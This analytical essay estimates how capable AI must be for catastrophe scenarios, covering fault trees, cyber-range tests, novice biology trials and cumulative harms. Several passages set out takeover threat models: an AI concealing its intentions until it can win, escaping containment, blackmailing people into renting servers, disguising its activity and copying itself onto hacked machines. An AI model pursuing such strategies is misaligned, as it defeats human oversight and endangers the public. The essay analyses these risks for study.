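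The remaining abilities won't all matter equally. Murray and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Rodriguez and others that drew on more than 12,000 real cyber incidents involving AI. The study used expert estimates to identify bottlenecks, defined as steps that take at least 10 per cent of an attack's total resources. An AI that greatly reduces the resources needed for a bottleneck changes the attack far more than one that speeds up an easy step.

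People can supply planning as well as technical skill. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument about power-seeking AI concerns systems that combine advanced abilities, the capacity to make and carry out plans, and an accurate understanding of what gaining power would achieve. The head of an intelligence agency may already have the last two, and could use an AI that is excellent at hacking but hopeless at strategy to carry out a plan that neither could manage alone. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, also relied on people for its planning and intelligence work, which took years.

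A human partner can supply some of the abilities a loss-of-control scenario would otherwise require of the AI, which turns the scenario into misuse, but there are limits to this. One person can direct only so many systems, so a plan with thousands of simultaneous decisions still requires the AI to do the planning. Investigators may also intercept messages between the person and the AI. Finally, the plan needs a person who wants the outcome, and a coup will attract more willing partners than human extinction.

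### Defences and circumstances

Each remaining ability then needs a level, which depends on the defenders the AI faces. If the electricity companies connect their office computers directly to the grid controls, a moderately skilled AI may be able to reach those controls. If they keep the two physically separate, the AI needs more skill or an accomplice inside. If engineers can run every substation by hand, they may restore power in hours, and better hacking won't extend the blackout to two weeks.

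The analyst then adds the circumstances. The gang needs a model without effective safeguards, enough money to run several copies of it, and enough time to prepare. It also has to let the model act for a month without approving every move. The requirement should include these conditions because they can partly make up for lower capability.

Suppose a model has a one in four chance of breaking into any given company, and each attempt is independent. If the plan depends on five named companies, the chance of getting into all of them is about 1 in 1,000. If any five out of twenty will do, the chance is 59 per cent. The second plan is far more likely to succeed with the same model, provided the attackers can make twenty attempts.

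### How much harm the scenario requires

What a scenario requires of the AI depends on the outcome as much as the method. In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, RAND scientist Michael Vermeer considers the strictest possible outcome, the death of every human. His team asked whether AI could cause this, leaving aside whether it would try. They concluded that launching all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads would probably leave survivors. A pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. A combination of pathogens might be deadlier, but the AI would have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The AI could also make Earth uninhabitable with a few hundred megatons of extremely powerful greenhouse gases, if it could hide their production.

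The team derived four requirements from these cases. The AI must have extinction as its objective, control the relevant physical systems, persuade people to help it and hide its actions, and be able to keep operating after society collapses. Only some of these are capabilities in the sense used here. An objective is a tendency, and a government could give an AI control of physical systems, so the AI would not have to seize them. Willing accomplices would reduce the need for persuasion. The last requirement is the hardest to remove from the list of capabilities the AI needs, since few people would be left to supply anything.

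That requirement largely disappears if the outcome is ten million deaths, because power stations and data centres could keep running. Kaj Sotala's *Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk* focuses on these lesser outcomes. He calls abilities that could lead to catastrophe by themselves *crucial capabilities*, and argues that they could emerge anywhere between narrow AI and superintelligence. His main examples are biological warfare, cyberwarfare and social manipulation.

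Sotala's *Some conceptual highlights from “Disjunctive Scenarios of Catastrophic AI Risk”* distinguishes two levels of advantage. A decisive strategic advantage is enough for complete world domination, and the classic takeover argument relies on it. A major strategic advantage is enough to pose a catastrophic risk to human society, which he takes to mean ten million deaths or more. An AI could have a major advantage without a decisive one. For example, it might destroy much of civilisation and itself in the same attack.

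Sotala argues that an AI could be dangerous without being superintelligent. People worry about a superintelligence because it would, by assumption, have every ability that a takeover requires. An AI with only those abilities would be just as dangerous, even if it were mediocre at everything else. This also answers the objection that intelligence has many dimensions and no AI will excel in all of them, because the AI has to excel only in those the scenario uses. The level it needs depends on the defences. In Sotala's example, an AI must be more capable at biological attack if the world is better at biological defence.

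Sotala adds that a cautious AI might hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, but one with rivals may not be able to wait that long. Suppose it has a 10 per cent chance of seizing power today and would have a 40 per cent chance in a year, but there is an 80 per cent chance that a rival acts before then. Waiting gives it only an 8 per cent chance, so it does better by acting now. The attempt could kill millions of people even if it fails.

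An AI might act before it is strong enough to win, but an early attempt might do little damage because a weak system could get caught. To cause a catastrophe, the AI still needs at least one crucial capability that works against the defences it meets.

The AI also doesn't necessarily have to escape from its developers. Sotala lists several reasons people might deliberately release an AI, including profit, crime, ethical beliefs and confidence that it is safe. An AI could also remain officially confined while a company follows all its advice, because the advice has always been right and no employee wants to risk their job by ignoring it. In these cases, the analyst can remove escape from the list of required abilities.

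### A fault tree for superintelligence

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, take nearly the opposite approach to Sotala. They start from one outcome, a major global catastrophe caused by a superintelligence that has improved itself and seized control, and map the ways it could happen. The superintelligence they model is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects.

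Their map is a fault tree. The disaster, or *top event*, is at the top, and logic gates connect it to the conditions below. With an AND gate, every condition directly below must hold. With an OR gate, one is enough. For two independent conditions with probabilities p and q, the formulas are:

AND: p × q

OR: 1 − (1 − p)(1 − q)

If two conditions are independent and each has a 50 per cent chance of holding, a disaster that needs both (an AND gate) has a 25 per cent chance, and one that either would cause (an OR gate) has a 75 per cent chance. *Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models* notes that, even without independence, a disaster that needs several conditions can't be more likely than the least likely of them. If any one of the conditions would cause the disaster, it is at least as likely as the most likely of them.

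The gates also show how capable the AI has to be. When two branches require different levels of the same ability, the AI needs the higher level to satisfy an AND gate but only the lower level to satisfy an OR gate. Analysts can then compare *minimal cut sets*, which *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) defines as the smallest combinations of failures that cause the top event. For the scenario to occur, the AI needs only enough capability for the least demanding set.

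The top event in Barrett and Baum's fault tree has two main branches, joined by an AND gate. The superintelligence must gain a decisive strategic advantage, and its actions must be unsafe. Each branch requires three conditions.

For the AI to gain the advantage:

- AI must be able to reach superintelligence by improving itself.
- Someone must build a *seed AI*, the system that starts the process.
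- Containment must fail.

For its actions to be unsafe:

- Human attempts to give it safe goals must fail.
- The AI must not make its own goals safe.
- Nobody must be able to deter it.

The seed AI branch has an OR gate with two main routes, a new design or an emulation of a whole human brain. Emulation has its own AND gate because researchers must scan a brain, translate the scan into a digital model and run the model. One kind of new design is a general AI at about human level or above, which could program better AIs because people can. Another is a "self-improvement specialist", which is worse than humans in most respects but exceptionally good at coding and AI research.

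That specialist lowers the general ability needed for the tree's top event. Barrett and Baum give no probabilities, so this example uses invented numbers. It scores general ability out of ten, with human level at 6. If human-level AI is the only route to a seed AI, a world whose best systems score 3 can't produce one, and the probability of the top event is zero. But one of those systems could be a specialist that scores 3 overall and excels at AI research. If it has a 20 per cent chance of working as a seed, and the other five conditions have a 10 per cent chance of all holding, the top event has a probability of 2 per cent. The general ability that developers need to reach has fallen from 6 to 3.

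The catastrophe at the top of the tree still needs a superintelligence, however. The specialist only makes it easier to start self-improvement, and the analyst must still ask whether self-improvement could take it as far as superintelligence. To lower the capability needed for the catastrophe itself, the analyst would have to add an OR branch for harm without superintelligence, such as an attack using one of Sotala's crucial capabilities.

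An incorrect gate can matter as much as a missing branch. Barrett and Baum write that containment fails if limits on self-improvement fail *or* if containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. Their next sentence describes an AI that becomes superintelligent *and* escapes containment. If self-improvement limits have a 50 per cent chance of failing and the later containment has a 20 per cent chance, the overall chance of failure is 60 per cent with "or" and 10 per cent with "and". The "and" reading fits their definition of containment better, because an AI that became superintelligent but stayed confined would not gain a decisive advantage.

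They acknowledge a similar uncertainty about whether building safe goals into the seed AI would be enough, or whether people would also have to guide it as it improved. They therefore label two of the gates on safety measures "AND/OR?" and suggest calculating the risk both ways.

A fault tree can also omit a route that nobody has thought of. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) trace the method's large-scale use to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety. They argue that such methods suit systems whose failures engineers can list in advance, and that AI operating in open-ended environments fits this poorly. Barrett and Baum include boxes for "other" routes, but nobody can say how capable an AI would need to be to take an unknown one. A fault tree therefore gives the lowest capability required by any route identified in it, and an unknown route may require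 less.

### Assumptions that authors leave out

Most takeover scenarios are written as stories, so readers have to infer what they require of the AI. In *Distinguishing AI takeover scenarios*, Clarke and Martin (2021) wrote that they had long been confused about how the published stories related to each other and what each assumed. They compared seven by how suddenly AI improves, whether one system or many take over, and how the systems' goals go wrong. All seven involve generally capable AI that can pursue its own plans, but the level of ability needed to take over varies widely between them.

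In the "brain in a box" story, a single AI suddenly becomes superintelligent in a world much like today's. It starts with almost no resources and may face opposition immediately, so it has to be able to overcome everyone else. Paul Christiano's *What failure looks like* includes a much slower story, in which people gradually give AI systems responsibility for law enforcement, companies and logistics. The systems pursue targets such as fewer reported crimes, which differ from what people want, and humanity loses control without a battle or a clear turning point. These systems must be capable enough for people to hand them the work, but they don't need to be able to defeat an army.

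Christiano's second story falls between these. AI systems that seek influence behave well until a war, natural disaster or major cyberattack weakens society, and then take advantage of the crisis. Because it has already done some of the damage, they could succeed with less ability than they would need in ordinary times.

Slower takeover scenarios require less capable AI than fast ones because they assume more about people. Companies and governments must keep deploying the systems for years despite warnings and perhaps accidents, and competition must be strong enough to explain why they do. A fair comparison counts the human decisions that have to go wrong, because the slow scenario will seem more believable than the fast one to a reader who looks only at the AI. The analyst can list those decisions as conditions in the final stage of the procedure.

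### Where the estimate goes wrong

A scenario may require less capability than its most dramatic version suggests. If a superintelligence invents a new weapon in the story, readers may conclude that the danger begins with superintelligence, even though an existing weapon would have killed as many people. To check what is required, the analyst can remove one ability at a time and look for another way to complete the step. If there is one, the scenario doesn't require that ability.

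Defences change over time, so holding them at today's level is another common error. An attack that would work in 2026 may fail in 2029 if companies have used AI to find and repair the flaws it exploits. Defences can also weaken. The blackout scenario becomes easier if a country has automated its power stations and dismissed the engineers who could run them by hand. The analyst should therefore state the date to which the requirement applies, and assume that defenders have the AI that would be available to them by then.

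Reading a test score as the ability to complete a whole plan causes errors of a different kind. Most tests measure something closer to one step. If an AI completes each of ten independent steps 90 per cent of the time, and any failure ends the plan, its chance of finishing is:

0.9 × 0.9 × … × 0.9 = 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35

So an AI that looks reliable on the test would fail about two times in three. It needs a success rate of about 93 per cent per step to finish half the time, and about 99 per cent to finish nine times in ten.

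The calculation changes if the AI can correct its mistakes. Suppose it notices a failed step with probability c and then tries that step once more. If p is its success rate per attempt, its chance of completing the step becomes:

p + (1 − p) × c × p

If p is 90 per cent and c is 50 per cent, the chance of success is 94.5 per cent for each step and 57 per cent for all ten. The table compares this with other invented cases, each with a 90 per cent chance of success at the first attempt.

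| After a failed step | Chance of completing all ten |
|---|---|
| The plan ends | 35% |
| The AI notices half its failures and retries those steps once | 57% |
| It notices every failure and retries once | 90% |
| It can retry indefinitely, but each failure has a 20% chance of exposing the plan | 80% |
| It can retry indefinitely, but each step has a 5% chance of being beyond its ability | 60% |

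Noticing a mistake is often the difficult part. Jackson and colleagues point out that language models can fail in ways that hide the errors in their output. An AI can see whether a login attempt worked, but it might not notice that it is wrong about a grid's backup supply until the last day. The final row matters too, because GPT-5 failed some tasks in METR's tests on every attempt.

The steps may not be independent either. Suppose the AI succeeds at 99 per cent of steps against the half of targets that are poorly defended, and at 81 per cent against the rest. Its average success rate per step is still 90 per cent, but it completes all ten steps against 90 per cent of the easy targets and 12 per cent of the hard ones. Overall it succeeds 51 per cent of the time, instead of the 35 per cent expected if the steps were independent. An attacker who can recognise the easy targets will do better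 still.

Multiplying is still correct if the figure for each step is the chance of success *given that all the earlier steps succeeded*. Bayesian networks, diagrams that record how the probability of one event depends on others, can represent this dependence. Jackson and colleagues see this as an advantage over simpler models, which often miss it, but note that well-calibrated estimates are difficult to get from experts. An average test score is still a poor substitute for such estimates.

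An analyst who divides the same plan into twenty steps but keeps the success rate at 90 per cent for each will calculate a 12 per cent chance that the whole plan succeeds, although the plan has not changed. Smaller steps should usually have higher success rates, so the analyst has to estimate the rates again.

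## Scenarios that need only partial systems

Partial systems, which beat people at only a minority of cognitive tasks, can still contribute to large-scale harm if people supply the abilities the systems lack or rely on them where mistakes have serious consequences. The main scenarios are cyberattacks, biological attacks, accidents in critical or military systems, and slow damage to institutions.

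### Cyberattacks

A human attacker can choose the target and buy access to its network from other criminals. The AI then has to carry out dozens of steps of the intrusion with little help. Partial systems suit this work fairly well because the feedback is immediate. For example, trying a stolen password shows right away whether it opens an account.

The UK government's AI Security Institute tests this ability on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for practice attacks. The institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* gives results from April 2026 on a range with 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of a whole corporate network. The institute estimates that a person would need 20 hours to finish the range. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best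 model completed 16.

The AI Security Institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that in May, a newer version of Mythos Preview finished the same range in 6 of 10 attempts. It also finished a second range, focused on industrial equipment, in 3 of 10 attempts. The April version had got stuck in the office part of that network. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished the 32-step range in 3 of 10 attempts, so more than one company's model has this ability.

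Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate precisely. Three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent, and six with a rate from about 26 to 88 per cent. The apparent doubling could be partly luck, although the newer version's success on the second range makes a real improvement more likely. The improvement at each step could also be small. If the 32 steps were independent, a 30 per cent chance of finishing would require about 96 per cent reliability per step, and a 60 per cent chance about 98 per cent.

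Both ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company's network because the model starts with access to the network, nobody is defending it, and setting off an alarm has no consequences. If each of the 32 steps had a 5 per cent chance of alerting someone who could stop the attack, a model that would otherwise finish 60 per cent of the time would finish about 12 per cent of the time. However, the AI Security Institute found that results were still improving at the limit it set on computing power, so an attacker who could spend more on computing might do better than its tests suggest.

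AI systems are therefore capable of attacking small, weakly defended networks, but the range results don't show that they can attack well-defended ones. In 2026, AI agents also reached real systems without authorisation during tests.

Sceptics have a fair point about how much this matters. According to Epoch AI's review of the public evidence on Mythos Preview, they point out that GPT-5.5 matched that model on a range of cyber benchmarks and that no cyber catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. This is good evidence that releasing such a model doesn't quickly lead to disaster, but weaker evidence about what the model can do, because attackers also need a motive, money and a way past its safeguards.

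### Biological attacks

Many biosecurity specialists worry that AI could help someone without laboratory training make a dangerous pathogen. The AI would need to guide that person through practical work and figure out why an experiment failed. Anthropic's CB-1 threshold describes roughly this ability.

The best direct evidence comes from *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), a randomised trial of 153 people, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. An independent statistician assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

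Participants worked alone in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Their five tasks modelled the work of producing a virus from a known genetic sequence. The staff gave them goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick the right materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. The judges did not know which group each sample came from.

The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks:

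| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Trial team's planning assumption | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Prediction by experts and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Completed all three core tasks | 5.2% (4 of 77) | 6.6% (5 of 76) |
| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The groups differed by one person on the main measure, so the trial gives no sign that AI helped novices finish the whole sequence. But it can't rule out that AI made a difference. With so few successes, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62.

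Some intermediate results suggested that AI helped. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the team tracked, and it succeeded at cell culture about six days sooner. After seeing the results, Hong and colleagues pooled the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* concludes that a large effect is unlikely and that measuring the exact effect would take more participants.

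*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found that AI helped much more with computer-based work. Novices attempted difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). On three of the four tests that had expert scores, they also outperformed experts working without AI. The groups were small. Ten people without technical backgrounds alternated between working with and without AI, and 47 with technical backgrounds typically did one task each.

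Both studies used models from about the same period, so the difference in their results probably comes more from the tasks than the models. Answering a question about a failed experiment is easier than growing healthy cells. Zhang and colleagues also found that novices did not get the most out of the models, which often did better alone than the novices did with their help. Analysts should therefore rely more on the wet-lab trial when a misuse scenario depends on laboratory work, and can give the computer-based results more weight when trained scientists use AI for planning.

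### What a trial of 2025 models can say about later ones

Whether the trial's results would hold for newer models depends on why the novices failed. One explanation is that they lacked *tacit knowledge*, the practical know-how that people gain by doing experiments. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because a video can show how to handle equipment. If so, improving the written advice may not help much.

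Another explanation is that the models gave wrong advice. The AI group asked for its first materials sooner than the internet group but chose the correct ones at about the same rate, because the models often recommended the wrong items. In Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, Joe Torres, who co-authored the trial, describes answers that "looked plausible but were wrong". *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a SecureBio and RAND analysis of participants' conversations with the models, also found frequent errors and concluded that tacit knowledge wasn't the only barrier. It also shows that AI advice had become more accurate by 2026.

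That improvement makes the 5.2 per cent figure a poor estimate for a novice using a 2026 model. The improvement alone isn't enough to estimate the new figure, because accurate advice helps only if the novice can follow it. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate.

The internet-only group's success rate should stay useful for longer. It gives researchers a baseline for what novices can do without AI, which experts had disagreed about. The trial also shows how long this evidence takes to collect. One of its authors, writing for METR (2026), notes that companies launched four new frontier models while the trial was running, and suggests running a new one about every six months.

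The trial was easier than a real attack in some ways and harder in others. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and didn't have to obtain restricted materials or combine the tasks into one project. Olvera's *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard* adds that the virus was simpler than influenza and that nobody had to deploy it. But participants had only eight weeks and could not study at home or ask an expert, while a determined group might have years and at least one trained member.

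Robotic laboratories could reduce the need for manual skill. GPT-5 ran 36,000 experiments in one and cut the cost of making a protein by 40 per cent, according to Semafor's *AI bioterrorism risk on the rise, warns leading scientist*. But people chose the goal, set the limits of the experiments and improved some of the ingredients, according to *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026). An attacker would also need access to such a laboratory, and its owners could refuse suspicious work.

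AI can already supply much of the knowledge and planning for a biological attack, but nobody has shown that it can take a novice through the whole process. There is even less evidence for fully autonomous attacks. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project on its own or released a pathogen.

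### Accidents in critical and military systems

An accident requires only that people rely too much on an AI, which can happen even with simple software. In a flash crash, for example, automated trading programs react to each other so quickly that prices swing sharply before people can intervene.

The harm can spread much further when many organisations use the same system. Suppose ten electricity companies each have their own control software, and each program has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing during a heatwave. The chance that all ten fail is negligible. If all ten companies instead use the same AI, and it fails because of a flaw in how it responds to extreme heat, the chance that all ten fail could be close to 1 per cent.

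Speed can also make human supervision less useful. In Open Frontier, one of the British government's scenarios for 2030, people still approve military decisions, but AI has cut target selection from hours to seconds. Suppose an AI misidentifies 100 targets out of 10,000. An officer with an hour to check each target might catch 90 of those mistakes, but only 20 with a few seconds. The number of missed mistakes would rise from 10 to 80 with no change in the AI.

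There is less evidence about these accidents than about cyberattacks. The Government Office for Science presents these military systems as part of an imagined future, so they aren't evidence of how often such accidents happen. The accidents require so little capability that current AI almost certainly has it. Whether an accident becomes a catastrophe depends mainly on where people use the AI and whether they can reverse its mistakes, so an error in a nuclear warning system could be far worse than the same error in a warehouse.

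### Slow damage to institutions

A catastrophe might also build up from many smaller harms. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) contrasts two hypotheses about how AI could cause human extinction or a permanent collapse. The *decisive* hypothesis is that a superintelligence causes a sudden, large-scale event. The *accumulative* hypothesis is that smaller disruptions gradually weaken society's ability to cope with shocks, until one more shock causes an irreversible collapse.

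She describes the difference in terms of three features of complex systems:

| Feature | Decisive hypothesis | Accumulative hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| How harm grows | A superintelligence's actions spread rapidly through the whole of society | Local harms add up and make each other worse |
| What AI reaches | All critical infrastructure | Some critical systems, which affect others over time |
| Feedback | The AI keeps reinforcing its own goals, and people can't correct it | Many AI systems, markets and governments react to each other |

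A simple invented model shows how the accumulative mechanism could work. A society starts with 100 points of resilience and collapses if a 60-point shock arrives when it has fewer than 60 left. AI causes 5 points of damage a year and institutions repair 3, so resilience falls by 2 points a year and reaches 60 after 20 years. After that, a 60-point shock, which the society could have survived at the start, would make it collapse.

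Feedback shortens that time. If weaker institutions also do less repair, restoring only 3 per cent of the remaining resilience each year, the society falls below 60 points after 16 years. It never falls that far if repair keeps up with damage. The model leaves out nearly everything about real societies, but it shows that the hypothesis depends on repair as much as on harm.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the process with a story set in 2035. AI-generated propaganda and mass surveillance have eroded trust, household devices have become easy to hack, and automated trading has made markets unstable. Attackers then use AI to shut down power grids on three continents. Markets crash, people distrust official information, and governments are too busy with their own crises to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

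Different people and programs cause the harms in this sequence for different reasons, and nobody directs the whole process. Each program needs to be good at only one thing, such as making fake videos. The sequence therefore doesn't require a superhuman system to plan it or an AI that can defeat humanity. Accounts of gradual disempowerment, a related scenario in which people slowly hand over their role in running society, usually involve more capable AI.

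Most of the individual abilities already exist. AI can produce convincing fake media, analyse surveillance data and trade automatically. The attack on three continents' power grids is much harder, and goes well beyond the abilities shown in the AI Security Institute's tests. However, the hypothesis doesn't depend on that attack, because a war or a natural disaster could be the final shock. The AI would then only need to have helped weaken society beforehand.

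There is far less evidence that the harms would accumulate as the hypothesis requires. Civilisations have collapsed before without ending humanity. Kasirzadeh replies that the modern world is much more closely connected, and cites how COVID-19 disrupted economies and supply chains worldwide. The pandemic shows how quickly a shock can spread, but societies recovered from much of the disruption, so it is not evidence that a similar shock would cause permanent collapse.

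Another objection is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. Kasirzadeh sees the complexity as an advantage because it encourages a fuller view of AI's effects. That only partly answers the objection, because a hypothesis that could explain any series of bad events would be hard to test. But she also recommends simulating the interactions on computers, which would require researchers to state how quickly damage spreads and how quickly institutions repair it.

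Several findings would count against the hypothesis:

- Trust and public services return to their earlier levels after each AI-related crisis.
- Failures in one area, such as finance, rarely make other areas more fragile.
- AI helps institutions repair damage at least as fast as it helps to cause it.
- Simulations reach permanent collapse only with unrealistic assumptions.

Evidence that recovery was taking longer after each crisis would support the accumulative hypothesis. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider this hypothesis less likely than the decisive one. That doesn't make them equally likely, and there isn't yet enough evidence to put a useful probability on the accumulative hypothesis.

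### The same AI in two different worlds

Slow Burn and Open Frontier are useful for thinking about what else matters besides capability. AI progress slows in both after 2028. The Government Office for Science scores each scenario from 1 to 5 on six factors:

| Factor | Slow Burn | Open Frontier | What a high score means |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 1 | More capable AI |
| Distribution | 3 | 5 | More developers, and wider access to the best models |
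| Security | 4 | 2 | AI is easier to control, and harm is less severe |
| Adoption | 1 | 3 | People use AI more and give it more autonomy |
| Labour displacement | 1 | 3 | AI replaces more workers |
| Global cooperation | 3 | 2 | Countries agree on more rules |

In Slow Burn, AI helps companies find and fix security flaws, and new software has far fewer of them. Organisations give AI limited access because of legal and safety concerns. This is a fairly ordinary path for a new technology, close to the one Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect when they describe AI as "normal technology".

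In Open Frontier, criminals and states use AI to run cyber campaigns that last for weeks, and businesses often give AI systems extensive access to their computers. Wide access to the models also helps security somewhat, because more people can examine them for faults, but not enough for defenders to keep up.

The comparison supports the view that access and defence can matter more than the level of capability, but it can't prove this, because the scenario writers chose the scores and changed several factors at once. Open Frontier has more international tension and more widespread AI use than Slow Burn, so an analyst can't attribute all the extra harm to downloadable models. Both scenarios also assume better AI than existed in mid-2026, so both might be worse than a world in which progress had stopped that year.

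Slow Burn also involves some harm. Hostile states use AI agents to persuade voters, and fake media undermines trust in elections. Many young people depend on AI companions and have less motivation to form human relationships. The accumulative hypothesis describes gradual harms of this kind, but an analyst who looks only at the scenario's security score of 4 out of 5 could miss them.

### How bad the worst outcome could be

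The clearest way partial systems could lead to a global catastrophe, meaning several million deaths, is through a biological attack. A contagious pathogen can keep spreading after the attack is over, whereas engineers can start restoring computers once they have stopped an intrusion.

People with the skill to make a biological weapon rarely want to use one. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* quotes a warning from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI could remove this protection by giving the skill to malicious people who would otherwise lack it. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, argue that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic laboratory skills. The wet-lab trial gives this some support, since more than half of the internet-only group succeeded at cell culture, which organisers had expected to depend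 heavily on practical experience.

Specialised AI could also help experts make something new. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used AI models to design complete genomes for 16 working viruses that infect *E. coli* bacteria. This is a long way from a human pandemic, but it shows that a model can be very good at biological design without being generally intelligent.

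The first argument against this kind of scenario is that many steps all have to succeed. Olvera points out that if each of seven steps has a 50 per cent chance of success, the chance that all seven succeed is less than 1 per cent. Most of the difficult steps are physical, and AI helps much less with those. Even if AI made one of the seven steps certain to succeed, the overall chance would only double, from 0.8 to 1.6 per cent.

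That calculation describes a single attempt, so the risk also depends on how many groups try. With fifty independent groups, the chance that at least one succeeds would rise from 32 to 54 per cent, compared with a rise from about 1.6 to 3.1 per cent with two groups. These figures are only illustrative. Successful biological attacks have been extremely rare, as Transformer notes, and most people have no wish to commit one. If that remains true when the work becomes easier, a small improvement from AI will add little risk.

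Governments and companies can also strengthen defences. The UK is setting up an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Its research will include work on vaccines and on preventing AI from helping people build weapons. RAND argues that no single safeguard will be enough and favours combining several, including restrictions on access and checks on orders for the ingredients.

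The other routes to a global catastrophe seem less direct. To cause one, a cyberattack would have to disrupt food, water or medical care across many countries for a long time. A military accident could be worse than any of these if it started a nuclear war, but that would depend on governments connecting unreliable AI to decisions about nuclear weapons. The accumulative hypothesis allows for the greatest harm, permanent collapse, but has the weakest evidence.

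A global catastrophe is possible with partial systems, most plausibly through a biological attack by people who already have some of the necessary skills. Extinction would be much harder to cause, because finding isolated survivors would take long, open-ended planning, which partial systems are poor at.

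## Scenarios that need human-level systems

Human-level systems match most humans at most cognitive tasks, so they could do most of what a remote worker does. A gang, company or government that has only partial systems still needs many people to run it, and those people can resign, strike, leak documents or refuse an order. It would need far fewer people if software did the work of its accountants, programmers and analysts.

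Developers can also copy a human-level AI worker. It takes about two decades to raise and train an engineer, but a company with one AI engineer can start another as soon as it has a spare computer. Three scenarios build on this: AI systems could defeat humanity by outnumbering it, a few people could use AI workers to seize a country, or people could hand over so much work that they lose their influence without anyone attacking them.

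All three scenarios also require physical work at some point, such as guarding a building or repairing a power line. A system that can only work remotely needs either robots or people who cooperate to do that work.

### Winning by numbers

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, argues in Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI no cleverer than people could defeat humanity, whereas the usual argument for an AI takeover relies on a system far beyond human experts. He sets aside the question of motive and asks whether AI systems would succeed if people kept building ones that coordinated against humanity.

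His estimate of their numbers starts from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which forecasts how much computing transformative AI will need. He assumes that training the first human-level system takes 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ operations a second. The computing used for training could then run the system for:

10³⁰ / 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 300 million years

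If training took one year, the same hardware could run about 300 million copies for the next year. That is more than 100 times the personnel of the US armed forces, and about 6 per cent of the world's working-age population. The copies could then earn money to rent more computers, and find ways to run more copies on each one.

Current models suggest a much smaller starting number. By a common rule of thumb, training a language model takes about six operations per parameter for each token (a word or part of a word), and generating text takes about two. Training on D tokens therefore uses as much computing as generating 3D tokens, whatever the size of the model:

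copy-years = 3D / (tokens per second × seconds in a year)

Suppose a developer trains a model on 30 trillion tokens, which is plausible for a large model in 2025, and each copy generates 100 tokens a second. The computation used in training could run about 28,500 copies for a year, roughly a ten-thousandth of Karnofsky's figure. The rule leaves out reinforcement learning, which adds to the training computation and so raises the number of copies. It also leaves out the extra computation needed to work with long documents, which lowers the number.

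Prices also make 300 million copies look far off. The median OpenAI researcher's workload costs $2,400 a day at list prices, so 300 million such workloads would cost about $263 trillion a year, more than twice the output of the world economy. List prices probably exceed the cost of running the models, and one researcher may use several agents at once. But even at a hundredth of the price, the workloads would cost $2.6 trillion a year.

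Raj's *AI is now building AI* reports that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents working at any one time on its most-used internal platform in August 2026. The company's hardware could run more, since it also has to serve customers. The figure suggests that the first human-level AI would begin with a workforce the size of a very large company's. Copies can work around the clock, so 28,500 of them could put in the hours of about 125,000 full-time employees. If the number of copies doubled every six months, it would take nearly seven years to reach 300 million.

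A large AI workforce would still have to survive long enough to use its advantage. Karnofsky expects the AIs to behave well at first, while people spread them through companies and armies. Some would then look for a base that people can't shut down. They might persuade or blackmail people into renting servers for them, or fake normal activity on a company's own machines. From there they could make money, develop weapons and break into other computer systems until they were strong enough to attack.

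This scenario requires an AI that can break into well-run networks, manage human accomplices, hide its work for months and plan over even longer periods. It belongs at the top of the human-level band, because the British government describes that band as one in which people provide most high-level direction.

Running fewer copies of human-level AI would help less than it might seem, because it would leave a great deal of spare computing power for a rogue system to take or rent. Karnofsky quotes Carl Shulman's phrase for this, "dry tinder everywhere, waiting for sparks". One AI that hacked into enough servers could start copying itself.

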